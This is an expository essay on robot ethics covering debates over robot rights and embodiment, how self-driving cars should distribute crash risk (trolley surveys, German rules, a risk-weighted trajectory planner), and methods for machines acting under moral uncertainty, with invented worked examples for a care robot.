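In October 2017, at an investment conference in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a talking robot with a humanlike face. Bryson called this insulting because the country did not recognise the full rights of many human beings, particularly women and migrant workers.

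Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk turned this kind of complaint into a general argument in their 2020 paper *Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead*. They argue that robots are not the kind of thing anyone could grant or deny rights to, because robots are tools through which people act on one another. They also say the debate draws attention away from people whom machines already harm, such as the badly paid workers who label training data and those whom automated systems watch or discriminate against. The woman whom a robot vacuum cleaner filmed in the bathroom is another person the debate could overlook.

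Gunkel thinks that concern for robots and concern for people need not come at each other's expense, and that a robot's rights would not have to be human rights. He also thinks that asking how societies decide who deserves moral concern can help the people those decisions have excluded.

Whether the two concerns compete is partly a matter of fact. Conferences and research budgets are limited, but a philosopher who stopped writing about robots would not necessarily start writing about data workers. The charge is stronger against legal status than against philosophical discussion. If a robot could be liable in its own name, its maker might use it as a shield, and the person it injured would be worse off. The charge is weakest if robots might really suffer, because then they would be among those the debate is supposed to protect. Birhane and van Dijk can set that possibility aside only because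 they have already concluded that robots are not the kind of thing that can suffer.

### Does a body make a difference?

A body affects what people believe a robot is owed. Ladak and colleagues asked 1,163 people in 2024 to judge AI systems with different combinations of features. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (Pasandi and Pasandi, 2026) reports that four features led participants to give a system more moral consideration: physical embodiment, helpful behaviour towards others, autonomous decisions and emotional expression. A talking robot may have all four, so people will probably feel moral concern for robots sooner than for the same software on a screen.

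It is much less clear that a body makes consciousness more likely. In 2023 Patrick Butlin and colleagues assessed AI systems against indicators taken from scientific theories of consciousness, and concluded that no system of the time met them. Most of the indicators concern how a system processes information, for example whether it makes the same information available to all its parts. One indicator, embodiment, requires only that the system model how its outputs change what it senses. A program steering a simulated animal could do that, even though a factory arm repeating one movement does not.

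Other theories give the body a larger role. Pasandi and Pasandi draw on a tradition in philosophy and cognitive science which holds that thought and experience arise from a body's active interaction with the world. But they count data centres and chat windows as parts of an AI system's body, and under a definition that broad, a robot has no advantage over a chatbot. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in 2025 that consciousness may depend on being alive, and on the brain constantly keeping its body within the limits it needs to survive. If he is right, motors and cameras are the wrong kind of body. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery runs low, but it does not have to keep rebuilding itself to continue existing.

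Smids discusses a machine that is harder to classify, a wheeled robot that the engineer Kevin Warwick connected to a network of neurons grown from rat foetuses. Signals from outside passed through this living tissue to the motor. Warwick has speculated about whether a similar network with as many neurons as a human brain would be conscious. If it might be, that is because it is made of neurons, since the same wheels controlled by an ordinary computer would not raise the question.

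A robot's body is therefore weak evidence of moral status, and on some theories it is no evidence at all. The body would matter more if there were already reason to think that the software could feel, because it would then affect what could hurt the robot and perhaps what killing it would mean. Under Bryson's design, a copy of the memory is always stored elsewhere, so crushing the robot might hurt it, but it might also carry on in a new body the next day.

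## How a self-driving car should share out risk, from 2014

Winfield's team declined to give their robot a rule for choosing which of two people to save. Makers of self-driving cars had less freedom to omit such a rule. In 2014 the transport researcher Noah Goodall argued that even a car with properly working sensors and software would sometimes crash, because a heavy vehicle at speed cannot stop or turn instantly when something crosses its path. The car's actions in the last second before a crash depend on choices its programmers made much earlier.

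### From trolleys to cars

Many people compared this to the trolley problem, which goes back to a 1967 paper by the philosopher Philippa Foot. A runaway trolley is heading for five people stuck on the tracks. A bystander can pull a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Most people think the bystander may do so. In another version, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, and most people think that is wrong. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson sees the problem as explaining why the two answers differ when one person dies and five are saved in both cases.

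Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, notes that Frances Kamm imagined a self-driving ambulance as early as 1996. Its programmers had to decide whether it should always take the fastest route to hospital, even if that meant hitting pedestrians. Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* (2015) describes a trolley case used in early 2012 to warn engineers not to assume that a car's design always has one right answer. Newspapers began comparing self-driving cars to the trolley problem around 2015.

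*The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (Nyholm and Smids, 2016) gives a typical example. A truck suddenly leaves its lane and heads straight for a self-driving car with five passengers. If the car stays where it is, all five will die. If it swerves onto the pavement, it will kill an elderly pedestrian.

### What people want from other people's cars

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, asked nearly 2,000 Americans about such cases across six online surveys. In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its only passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on the number of lives at stake, and in the second survey, of 451 people, only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian.

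People were less keen to own such a car. The third survey asked 259 people to imagine themselves in the car with someone else, such as a family member. On average they still leaned towards calling the sacrifice moral, but their median rated likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them both was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect its passengers even if that meant killing 10 or 20 pedestrians. Most did not want the law to force the choice on them either. In the last survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without a law requiring such sacrifices and 21 with one.

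Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan compare this to parents objecting to compulsory vaccination. Everyone may be better off if everyone takes part, but each person has a reason to stay out. They warn that a law requiring self-sacrificing cars could cause more deaths than it prevented if it delayed the spread of cars that avoid most ordinary accidents.

That warning depends on people acting as they said they would. The participants answered just after reading about their own deaths, and few car dealers would prompt buyers to think about that. It also depends on the person at risk choosing the car. Someone who hails a driverless taxi probably compares prices and waiting times, and may never find out how the car would behave in a crash.

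The same team then built a website, the Moral Machine, to find out whose lives people wanted a car to spare. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each scenario, a car was about to kill one of two groups, depending on whether it swerved, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. The scenarios varied nine factors: humans or pets, staying on course or swerving, passengers or pedestrians, more lives or fewer, men or women, young or old, crossing legally or illegally, fit or unfit, and higher or lower social status.

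Several factors changed at once, so the researchers calculated how much each one altered a character's chance of survival, averaged over the others. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Being young rather than old raised the chance of survival by 49 percentage points. The preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers was weak.

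Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three groups by their pattern of answers. The Western group contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern group includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern group contains Latin America, France and some territories with French ties. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern group and stronger in the Southern one. People in Southern countries also favoured women and fit people more strongly, but their preference for humans over pets was weaker. In poorer countries with weaker legal institutions, people were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

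The participants were volunteers who had found the website, so they may not represent their countries. A larger problem is how governments should use the answers. People in countries with more economic inequality more strongly preferred to save those of high status, so a car programmed to match local opinion there would let an existing inequality affect who survives a crash.

Both projects asked what a car should do, but people may judge a machine differently from a human driver. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues tested this in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many* (2015), using two online experiments with 316 participants. They described a runaway train in a mine that would kill four miners unless someone diverted it towards one. Some participants were told that a repairman could divert it, and others that a robot could. Participants expected the robot, more than the human, to sacrifice the one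 miner, and blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing. They blamed the human more for diverting the train than for doing nothing.

The difference may depend on the scenario. In *AI in the Sky*, a later study from the same laboratory, a human drone pilot or a machine had to decide whether to launch a missile at terrorists and risk killing a child. Among participants willing to judge the machines morally, more than 80% thought the missile should be launched, whether the pilot or a machine was deciding. They still blamed the pilot and the machine differently, apparently because they saw only the pilot as part of a chain of command. A car maker therefore cannot assume the public will excuse its car for doing what a frightened driver would have done.

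### The German rules of 2017

In 2016 a Mercedes-Benz manager reportedly said that the company's self-driving cars would put their passengers' safety first. According to Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, the company later said that the press had misquoted him and that Mercedes-Benz had no right to weigh the value of human lives.

The first official guidelines came from Germany the following year. The transport minister had appointed a fourteen-member Ethics Commission, chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, that included philosophers, lawyers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Its *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) contains twenty rules. Cars should drive defensively to avoid dilemmas. If harm is unavoidable, human life comes before animals and property. The ninth rule strictly prohibits "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender,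 physical or mental constitution)". This rules out the strong preference for the young found in the Moral Machine. Awad and colleagues accept that governments need not follow public opinion, but warn them to expect a backlash the first time a car sacrifices children.

The Commission forbids setting one victim's life against another's, in line with a 2006 ruling by Germany's constitutional court that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. But it says that programming a car to reduce the number of people injured may be justifiable, because nobody knows at the time of programming who the victims will be. If the program lowers everyone's risk equally, it is in the interest even of those it later harms. The Commission compares such programming to compulsory vaccination.

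Equal reduction is a demanding condition. A rule to steer towards the smaller group would not meet it, because the rule would reduce risk more for people who travel in full buses than for people who usually cycle alone. Simpson and Müller's standard for armed robots is less strict, since it can allow some people to benefit more than others. The Commission also failed to agree on cases in which several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many to save.

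The Commission does not require passengers to give up their lives for others, but it adds that people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who are not involved. In Nyholm and Smids's example, this seems to mean that the car should not swerve into the pedestrian, even though swerving would save four more lives overall. The rule is harder to apply to the Commission's own example, in which a car on a hillside road meets children playing. If the children count as uninvolved, the car may not sacrifice them, but the passenger has no duty to go over the cliff.

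### Are dilemmas the right cases?

Nyholm and Smids argue that such examples are a poor guide to programming cars. The bystander at the switch has to decide alone and at once, whereas many people plan a car's behaviour in advance, for whole classes of situations. The trolley story leaves out legal and moral responsibility, which designers cannot ignore. It also stipulates who will die, but a real car can only estimate what will happen. The truck might turn back into its lane, the passengers might survive the collision, and the pedestrian might jump clear.

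Another objection comes from the physics of driving. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* argues that in every realistic version of the dilemma, the car should simply make its best emergency stop. Tyres have limited grip, so a car that uses some of it to turn has less left for braking.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich calls extreme situations a distraction from everyday ones, such as approaching a pedestrian crossing or turning left at a junction. A car that slows down at every crossing is safer for pedestrians but delays everyone behind it. Because these choices affect a whole city, he thinks its people have to agree on them politically and can't rely on a moral theory to settle them.

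Critics also question whether opinion surveys can show how a car ought to behave. Nyholm reports John Harris's objection that societies should settle matters of life and death through careful legal and moral deliberation, not through gut reactions to cartoons. Awad and colleagues answer that even a perfect ethical solution would be useless if the public rejected it and kept driving themselves. This is a good reason to find out what people will accept, but a survey could show that a rule is popular without showing that it is fair to the people it puts at risk.

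These objections count against using trolley cases as a model, but the moral question remains. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, reply that cars distribute risk among road users in ordinary traffic, whether or not anyone programmed them to, and that braking cannot avoid this. Even an emergency stop protects the pedestrian in front partly by putting the driver behind at more risk. A car passing a cyclist has to choose how much room to leave on each side, and moving away from the cyclist brings it closer to oncoming traffic.

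A small change in how much room a self-driving car leaves a cyclist has a tiny effect on any one journey, but a fleet repeats it. Suppose a car has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing a cyclist each time it passes one, and a slightly narrower gap doubles that chance. No passenger would notice the difference, but if the fleet passes cyclists 500 million times a year, the narrower gap raises expected deaths from five to ten a year. Human drivers also differ in how much room they leave, though no single decision sets the distance for all of them.

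### How a planner scores a path

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, wrote software that distributes risk explicitly. At each time step, the planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each poses to each road user. It sets aside any path whose risk exceeds a fixed maximum, then chooses the path that scores best on risk, comfort and progress combined. If no acceptable path remains, it chooses based on risk alone.

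The risk to a person is R = p × H, where p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm it would do, from 0 (none) to 1 (the greatest possible). A neural network predicts where other road users will go, and the spread of its predictions gives p. To estimate H, the planner first calculates how abruptly the collision would change the person's speed:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

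Here m and v are the masses and speeds of the two parties, and α is the angle at which they collide. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a 75 kg pedestrian who is standing still, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2. A second formula turns this into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as cyclists. The term c_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit.

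The planner leaves out age and gender, as the German rules require. But an old pedestrian is more likely to die than a young one hit at the same speed. A planner that ignores age therefore underestimates the old person's risk and does not protect people equally.

Four principles then determine the cost of the risks on a path with n road users:

| Principle | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | J_B = ΣRᵢ / n | Favours the lowest average risk |
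| Equality | J_E = average difference in R between pairs of road users | Favours an even spread |
| Protecting the worst-off | J_M = (largest Hᵢ)^γ | Favours the path whose worst possible injury is mildest |
| Responsibility | J_R = Σ rᵢRᵢ | Gives less weight to people who caused the danger |

The planner adds them up as follows, with weights w that set the importance of each principle:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

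No single principle would be enough. Equality alone would allow a path that put everyone in equally great danger. Minimising total risk could put nearly all of it on one cyclist. The worst-off term doesn't account for how likely the injury is, and Geisslinger and colleagues add the exponent γ, which is at least 1, to reduce the term's influence.

The responsibility term is meant partly to discourage pedestrians who know that self-driving cars will stop from stepping in front of them. The number rᵢ is higher for people who break traffic rules, and drivers of heavy vehicles always carry a little responsibility. Geisslinger and colleagues admit that the software cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who runs into the road to escape an attacker.

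This term also shows how a small mistake in a formula can have moral consequences. In the 2022 version, J_B is an average but J_R is a sum. With three road users, a pedestrian with r = 0.5 therefore has a combined weight of 1/3 − 1/2 in the two terms. Because this weight is negative, the terms would reward the planner for putting the pedestrian in more danger. Geisslinger and colleagues say they intend the opposite, and averaging both terms would fix the mistake.

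### Two paths and three road users

Suppose a self-driving car with one passenger is about to overtake a cyclist while another car approaches. The self-driving car can pass close to the cyclist or move over the centre line. The numbers below are invented, and they give the chances of a collision per 100,000 such manoeuvres.

| | Close to the cyclist | Over the centre line |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger's risk | 10 × 0 = 0 | 20 × 0.35 = 7 |
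| Cyclist's risk | 10 × 0.8 = 8 | 0 |
| Oncoming driver's risk | 0 | 20 × 0.35 = 7 |
| Total risk | 8 | 14 |
| Worst possible harm | 0.8 | 0.35 |

A planner that minimises total risk would pass close to the cyclist, since the total is 8 on that path and 14 if the car crosses the centre line. A planner that protects the worst-off person would cross the centre line, because the worst possible injury there is much less severe. It would also cross if "worst-off" meant the person with the highest risk instead of the worst possible injury, since the highest individual risk would be 7 instead of 8. A selfish planner would pass close to the cyclist, because that path poses no risk to its passenger.

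The path the planner chooses depends on the constants used to combine the principles. If it leaves out responsibility and gives the other three principles equal weight, the average risk and the inequality add up to 8 in 100,000 for the path close to the cyclist and about 9.3 in 100,000 for the other, which slightly favours the first path. But with γ = 1, the worst-off term adds 0.8 to the first and 0.35 to the second. This term is thousands of times larger than the rest, so it alone determines the choice. In this example, γ would have to exceed about 50 before the planner chose to pass close to the cyclist. An engineer who adjusted γ to make the car drive more smoothly would also be deciding how much danger the cyclist should face.

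On a real road, the car could also stay behind the cyclist until the other car had passed. The maximum acceptable risk can require this by ruling out both ways of overtaking. This removes the dilemma and delays the passenger by a few seconds. If the maximum is too low, however, the car may hardly move, since driving always carries some risk.

### Testing the planner and choosing the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which factored in only the risk to its own car, and a standard one, which left risk out of its calculations. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios and compared the 100 highest risks in each group of road users. They found that the ethical planner kept its own car about as safe as the selfish one did, while greatly reducing the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

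The simulated crashes gave weaker support, because the ethical and selfish planners did similar amounts of harm to vulnerable road users. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to the small number of crashes and to inaccuracies in the risk estimates. The other road users followed fixed paths regardless of what the car did, so the test had to leave out the responsibility principle. The results show that a planner can shift calculated risk away from cyclists, but they do not yet show that fewer cyclists would be hurt.

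Researchers are still working out whose risk a planner should count. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) points out that earlier planners did not compare risk from different road users' points of view. It proposes a planner that can switch between these points of view, so engineers can see how the car would drive if it put a cyclist's risk ahead of its own.

Neither planner settles which weights are right. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights only as an example. They want a social consensus on the values, but also suggest that different countries, or even individual users, might choose their own. If passengers could choose, the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues suggest that many would favour their own safety, and the cyclist would have no say. A regulator could set the weights for everyone, but would have to state how much risk is acceptable and how to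 divide it. The United Nations body that harmonises vehicle rules has said that an automated vehicle "shall not cause any non-tolerable risk", but this standard doesn't specify how much risk is tolerable or how to divide it.

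## How a robot should act when moral theories disagree, from 2017

Designers of self-driving cars and other robots have to choose between moral principles without knowing which is right. The Andersons wanted machines to leave questions that divide ethicists to people, but robots will face such questions anyway. Bogosian (2017), in *Implementation of Moral Uncertainty in Intelligent Machines*, argued that earlier projects had not dealt adequately with the disagreement among moral philosophers, and that designers should make machines "fundamentally uncertain about morality". The same year, Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim argued in the collection *Robot Ethics 2.0* that programmers of self-driving cars should weight each moral theory by how likely it is to be right.

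### Doubt about facts, doubt about morality and disagreement

Bogosian adapted a method developed by the philosopher William MacAskill. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, introduce the problem with the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on eating out or on four mosquito nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Even knowing this, Alice may not know what she ought to do, because she is unsure how strong her duties to distant strangers are.

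Moral uncertainty differs from factual uncertainty. A care robot may lack information about whether a patient has taken her pill, which it could get by looking in the box. Moral uncertainty would remain even if the robot had every fact about her heart, because its designers might still be unsure how much her refusal to take a pill should count against the risk to her health. The robot itself presumably has no doubts, since its "credence" in a theory is a number that somebody has stored in it.

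People can disagree about what is right without any of them being uncertain. A nurse may be certain that staff must respect a patient's refusal, while the patient's daughter is equally certain that health comes first. Whoever sets up the robot has to deal with both views. Disagreement can still be a reason for doubt, and MacAskill and colleagues argue that people should be less sure of a moral view if others who are just as intelligent and thoughtful reject it. They add that people are generally overconfident. In psychological studies, people who said they were 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time. But the probability that a theory is true is different from the share of people who believe it, and several proposals for robots conflate the two.

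### Following the likeliest theory

Suppose a patient refuses her heart medicine. A care robot can respect the refusal (R), remind her later and notify a doctor if she still refuses (N), or alert a nurse at once (A). Its designers are unsure which of three moral views is right. The table gives their credence in each view and each option's choiceworthiness under that view, meaning how strongly the view favours it. The numbers are invented.

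| View | Credence | R | N | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy: her choice comes first | 0.45 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Welfare: her health comes first | 0.35 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Duty of care: carers must look after those in their charge | 0.20 | 2 | 8 | 10 |

The simplest method is to act on the theory with the highest credence. Here that theory is autonomy, so the robot respects the refusal. This method doesn't require comparing scores across theories, but here it rules out alerting the nurse even though the designers have a combined credence of 0.55 in views on which that is the best option.

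The result also depends on how they count theories. Suppose they notice that autonomy comes in two versions, which differ over whether a refusal made in severe pain counts, and they split the 0.45 into 0.23 and 0.22. Welfare is now the most likely single theory, so the robot alerts the nurse, although the patient is not in pain and both versions of autonomy still favour respecting her refusal. The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman proposed treating two views as one theory only if a person is certain that the views will never recommend different actions. MacAskill and colleagues reply that almost everyone would then have a tiny credence in each of a great many theories. A theory with a credence of 2% could determine the choice even if 98 nearly identical theories, with 1% each, recommended a different action.

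The designers could avoid this by choosing the option that is most likely to be right, which is alerting the nurse. But this method ignores how badly wrong an option may be. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of a doctor, Susan, who has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee. Giving the woman the whole dose would bring her welfare to 50, giving it all to the chimpanzee would bring the chimpanzee's to 100, and splitting it would bring each to 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. Splitting the dose is slightly wrong on both views, but any other choice risks a grave wrong. Most people would probably want Susan to split it.

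### Weighing the theories

Expected choiceworthiness takes account of both how likely a theory is and how much is at stake if it is true:

EC(option) = Σ (credence in a theory × choiceworthiness of the option on that theory)

For the heart patient, the totals are:

- EC(R) = 0.45 × 10 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.20 × 2 = 4.9
- EC(N) = 0.45 × 6 + 0.35 × 7 + 0.20 × 8 = 6.75
- EC(A) = 0.45 × 0 + 0.35 × 10 + 0.20 × 10 = 5.5

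The robot therefore reminds the patient and then notifies the doctor. Like splitting the dose, this is fairly good on all three views, though not the best on any of them.

*Making decisions when both morally and empirically uncertain*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that the same sum can include factual uncertainty. A reminder's score of 7 under the welfare theory might be an average, if a reminder that works is worth 10, one that fails is worth 4, and half of them work. If the robot learned from experience that fewer reminders work, it could lower the score, but no amount of this experience would show whether 0.45 is the right credence for autonomy.

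The method's weakness is that it adds scores from different theories as if they were in the same units. A theory's scores show only how large the differences between options are relative to one another. Multiplying them all by ten doesn't change the theory, just as a temperature difference stays the same in Celsius or Fahrenheit. But if autonomy's scores are multiplied by ten, to 100, 60 and 0, expected choiceworthiness is 45.4 for R, 31.05 for N and 5.5 for A, so the robot respects the refusal. Slightly more than doubling autonomy's scores is enough to make R the winner, and halving them makes A the winner.

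Some theories seem to share a unit. Susan's two views differ only about whether chimpanzees count, so a human's welfare can serve as a common measure. MacAskill and colleagues contrast this case with a pair of theories: a theory of rights that forbids killing one person to save fifty, and a utilitarian theory that requires it. They see no intuitive answer to which theory has more at stake, and they report that the philosopher Derek Parfit called this problem "fatal" to the whole project.

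### Counting ranks

Some moral theories only rank options. Immanuel Kant held that murder is worse than lying and that lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but MacAskill and colleagues think it makes no sense to ask how much worse on his view. For such theories, they use the Borda count, a voting rule, instead of expected choiceworthiness. An option gets one point for each option that a theory ranks below it, and the points are multiplied by the credence in that theory.

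With three options, the best gets 2 points, the middle one 1 and the worst 0. For the heart patient, the totals are 0.45 × 2 = 0.90 for R, 1.00 for N and 0.55 × 2 = 1.10 for A. A has the highest total, so the robot alerts the nurse. Multiplying autonomy's scores by ten doesn't change the result, because the options stay in the same order.

The drawback of this robustness is that a Borda count treats the step from 10 to 6 on the autonomy view as equal to the step from 6 to 0. MacAskill explains in *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty* that a voting rule is needed because ranking theories provide no measure of how much better one option is than another. If the designers trust the scores in the table, converting them to ranks discards information.

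The count also depends on how the options are divided. Suppose the designers replace N with two versions, a polite reminder and a curt one, and all three views rank the polite one just above the curt one. With four options, each view now gives its top choice 3 points. The polite reminder scores 2.00, alerting the nurse 1.65, respecting the refusal 1.35 and the curt reminder 1.00. The robot would now remind the patient instead of alerting the nurse, only because the designers added the curt reminder to the list. They could count each reminder as half an option, but they would then have to decide which actions are versions of the same one.

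### A parliament of theories

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, had already warned against simply applying the standard theory of rational choice to moral uncertainty, because under many moral theories people should not always maximise expected utility. He and Toby Ord worked out an alternative based on an imaginary parliament. Each theory has delegates in proportion to the credence placed in it, and the delegates bargain over many decisions and then vote.

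In the case of the heart patient, autonomy has 45 delegates, welfare 35 and duty of care 20. If the delegates vote for their favourite options, alerting the nurse wins with the 55 combined votes of welfare and duty of care. To stop a majority from deciding everything, Bostrom suggested that delegates should bargain as if an option's share of the vote were its chance of winning, even though the option with the most votes wins.

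This changes the result. Without a compromise, the delegates expect a 45% chance of R and a 55% chance of A. That prospect is worth 4.5 on the autonomy view, 5.5 on welfare and 6.4 on duty of care. N is worth 6, 7 and 8 on the same views, so every delegate has a reason to accept N. The parliament reaches the same answer as expected choiceworthiness without adding one theory's scores to another's. For a robot, however, somebody has to turn the bargaining into a procedure a computer can run, and the details of that procedure may determine the outcome.

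### Two voting methods in simulation

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) turned two such procedures into working programs. They trained simulated agents by trial and error on trolley problems set on a small grid. A utilitarian theory counted everybody harmed, while a deontological theory counted only the harm the agent caused. In the basic version, the agent could divert the trolley by standing on a switch.

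In Nash voting, a separate learning program represents each moral theory. Each program has a fixed budget of votes to cast for or against actions during a run, and learns to cast them to best serve its theory. The agent multiplies each program's votes by its theory's credence and takes the action with the highest total.

This led to two failures. When a run had only one decision, saving votes had no benefit, so each program used all its votes on the action it ranked highest. The theory with the higher credence then determined what happened, however many people were on the track. The problem was less severe when a run had two decisions and the number of people at risk in the second was not known in advance. The programs then saved some votes if few lives were at stake in the first.

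Nash voting also failed to produce compromises. In another version, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people or do nothing.

| | Push the man | Divert towards two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | −1 | −2 | −X, the number on the main track |
| Deontological score | −4 | −1 | 0 |

If X is large, diverting the trolley is nearly the best option under the utilitarian theory and avoids the worst option under the deontological theory. Apart from minor glitches, Nash voting never chose it. The programs began to choose it occasionally when Ecoffet and Lehman trained them without giving them the identity of the opposing theory.

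Their other method, variance voting, leaves no room for tactics. The computer works out each theory's votes directly from its scores:

vote = credence × (score − the theory's average score) ÷ the spread of the theory's scores

The spread is the standard deviation, based on the average variance over all the situations the agent meets. A theory therefore has more influence in situations where its scores for the options differ more than usual. Variance voting accounted for the number of people on the track and chose the compromise when the two credences were fairly close. For the heart patient, treated as a single decision, it gives −0.24 for R, 0.26 for N and −0.03 for A, so the robot reminds her. Multiplying autonomy's scores by ten also multiplies their spread by ten, so the votes stay the same.

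Variance voting failed when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" button that would harm a great many people. Pressing it scored far below any other action under both theories, at −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology, and the agent never pressed it. But in many cases where the agent had previously diverted the trolley, it now did nothing. The button had increased the spread of the utilitarian scores much more than that of the deontological ones, which weakened the utilitarian votes on all other actions.

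The same thing can happen on a hospital ward. Suppose the robot could also give the heart patient her medicine by force, and that this scores −100 on autonomy and 0 on the other two views. This option ranks below alerting the nurse on all three views. Yet adding it makes the difference between alerting the nurse and reminding the patient look tiny on the autonomy view, so variance voting switches from N to A. The patient's wishes count for less because the robot could have violated them much more seriously. Designers can delete an option that is worse than another on every theory, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that it is not obvious how to extend this remedy to less clear-cut cases.

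Ecoffet and Lehman do not expect anyone to find a method without such faults. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a voting rule without randomness cannot have two attractive properties at once unless it always follows a single voter. The first is that it never chooses an option if every voter prefers another. The second is that adding an option nobody chooses never changes the result. Variance voting has the first property, and Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting has only the second.

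Robots also make many decisions in a row. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson abandons the method he had defended with Torpman, which is to follow the most likely theory. He argues that this method can lead to a series of choices that is worse according to every theory a person finds at all credible, and that the Borda count and variance voting have the same defect.

This can happen with a Borda count. Suppose the care robot faces three yes-or-no decisions. In each, "yes" is worth 1 point more than "no" on two of the three views and 5 points less on the other, which is a different view each time. Any two views have a combined credence of more than half, so the robot chooses "yes" every time. The total on each view is 1 + 1 − 5 = −3, so choosing "no" every time would have been better on all three. A human ethics committee that votes on one case at a time could make the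 same mistake, but a robot may repeat it hundreds of times a day.

### Planning with hindsight

In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), Kolker, Pereira and colleagues have the people responsible for a machine rank the moral theories instead of giving them numerical credences. Theories they cannot decide between get the same rank. The program then compares whole plans using the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's method of imagining looking back on a decision from each way it might turn out. The team had applied this method to single actions in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023).

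A bad outcome is not always a reason for regret. Instead of a beauty product, a company might develop a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If the drug fails, the company has nothing to regret, because the risk was worth taking. The program counts an objection to an outcome only if another plan could have led to a better outcome and was expected beforehand to do better. It chooses the plan with the lowest total of objections, each weighted by the probability of the outcome it applies to.

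Kolker and colleagues tested this on an old dilemma. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own, and his neighbour Carla has some in her house. A delivery will arrive in 200 minutes. In every ten minutes without insulin, Hal has a 60% chance of dying and Carla a 10% chance. With their lives ranked equally, the program had Hal steal the insulin. It still did so after the team added an equally ranked rule against stealing, but the total of objections rose from 0.109 to 0.237. With a rule that allowed stealing if Hal paid, the program had him leave as much money as he could.

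When Carla's life ranked above Hal's, Hal had to stay at home and almost certainly die, because no benefit to him could justify any risk to her. Likewise, a care robot that ranked autonomy strictly above welfare would respect every refusal, however dangerous. Ranking theories removes the need for a common unit, but it also rules out trade-offs between theories of different rank.

The calculation took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop, but the problem was small, with 286 combinations of situation and time. Kolker and colleagues expect the computation to grow exponentially as problems get larger, and they recommend the program for small problems that deserve close ethical scrutiny.

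### Whose credences?

All these methods need someone to supply credences or rankings. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest using the designer's beliefs or surveying the people concerned. They also show how to train an agent so that its owner can change the credences later without retraining it. Kolker and colleagues leave the choice to whoever must approve the system, such as its owners, regulators or the people it affects.

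For the heart patient, the robot's decision depends heavily on the credence assigned to autonomy. If welfare and duty of care keep their relative weights, alerting the nurse has the highest expected choiceworthiness when that credence is below about 0.31. The reminder has the highest between 0.31 and 0.62, and respecting the refusal does above 0.62. A cautious hospital might choose 0.3 and the patient 0.7, and each could defend that figure.

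Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don’t Know*, replace credence with the share of the population that holds a view. They surveyed 99 Dutch car commuters, who each judged 16 transport schemes that would raise or lower car tax, travel time, injuries and deaths. A statistical model sorted the respondents into three groups: about 14% who cared only about lower tax, 65% who wanted improvements in everything, especially safety, and 22% who cared mostly about travel time.

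Martinho and colleagues then compared two imaginary AI systems that chose policies for a society. One used a single average set of preferences, and the other weighted the three groups by size. The systems disagreed on 85 of 5,000 random pairs of policies, or 1.7%. In one case, the averaging system chose a policy that saved time but caused more deaths, while the other chose a safer but slower one. Using a few groups instead of everyone's individual preferences also keeps the calculation short enough for a machine that has to decide in a split second.

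The study shows how to represent disagreement, but it probably does not capture moral uncertainty. If 14% of people care only about their car tax, that is no evidence of a 14% chance that road deaths do not matter. The problem of common units also recurs. Statistical models of this kind tend to assign larger numbers to people who answer more consistently, so a group's influence can depend on its consistency as well as its size.

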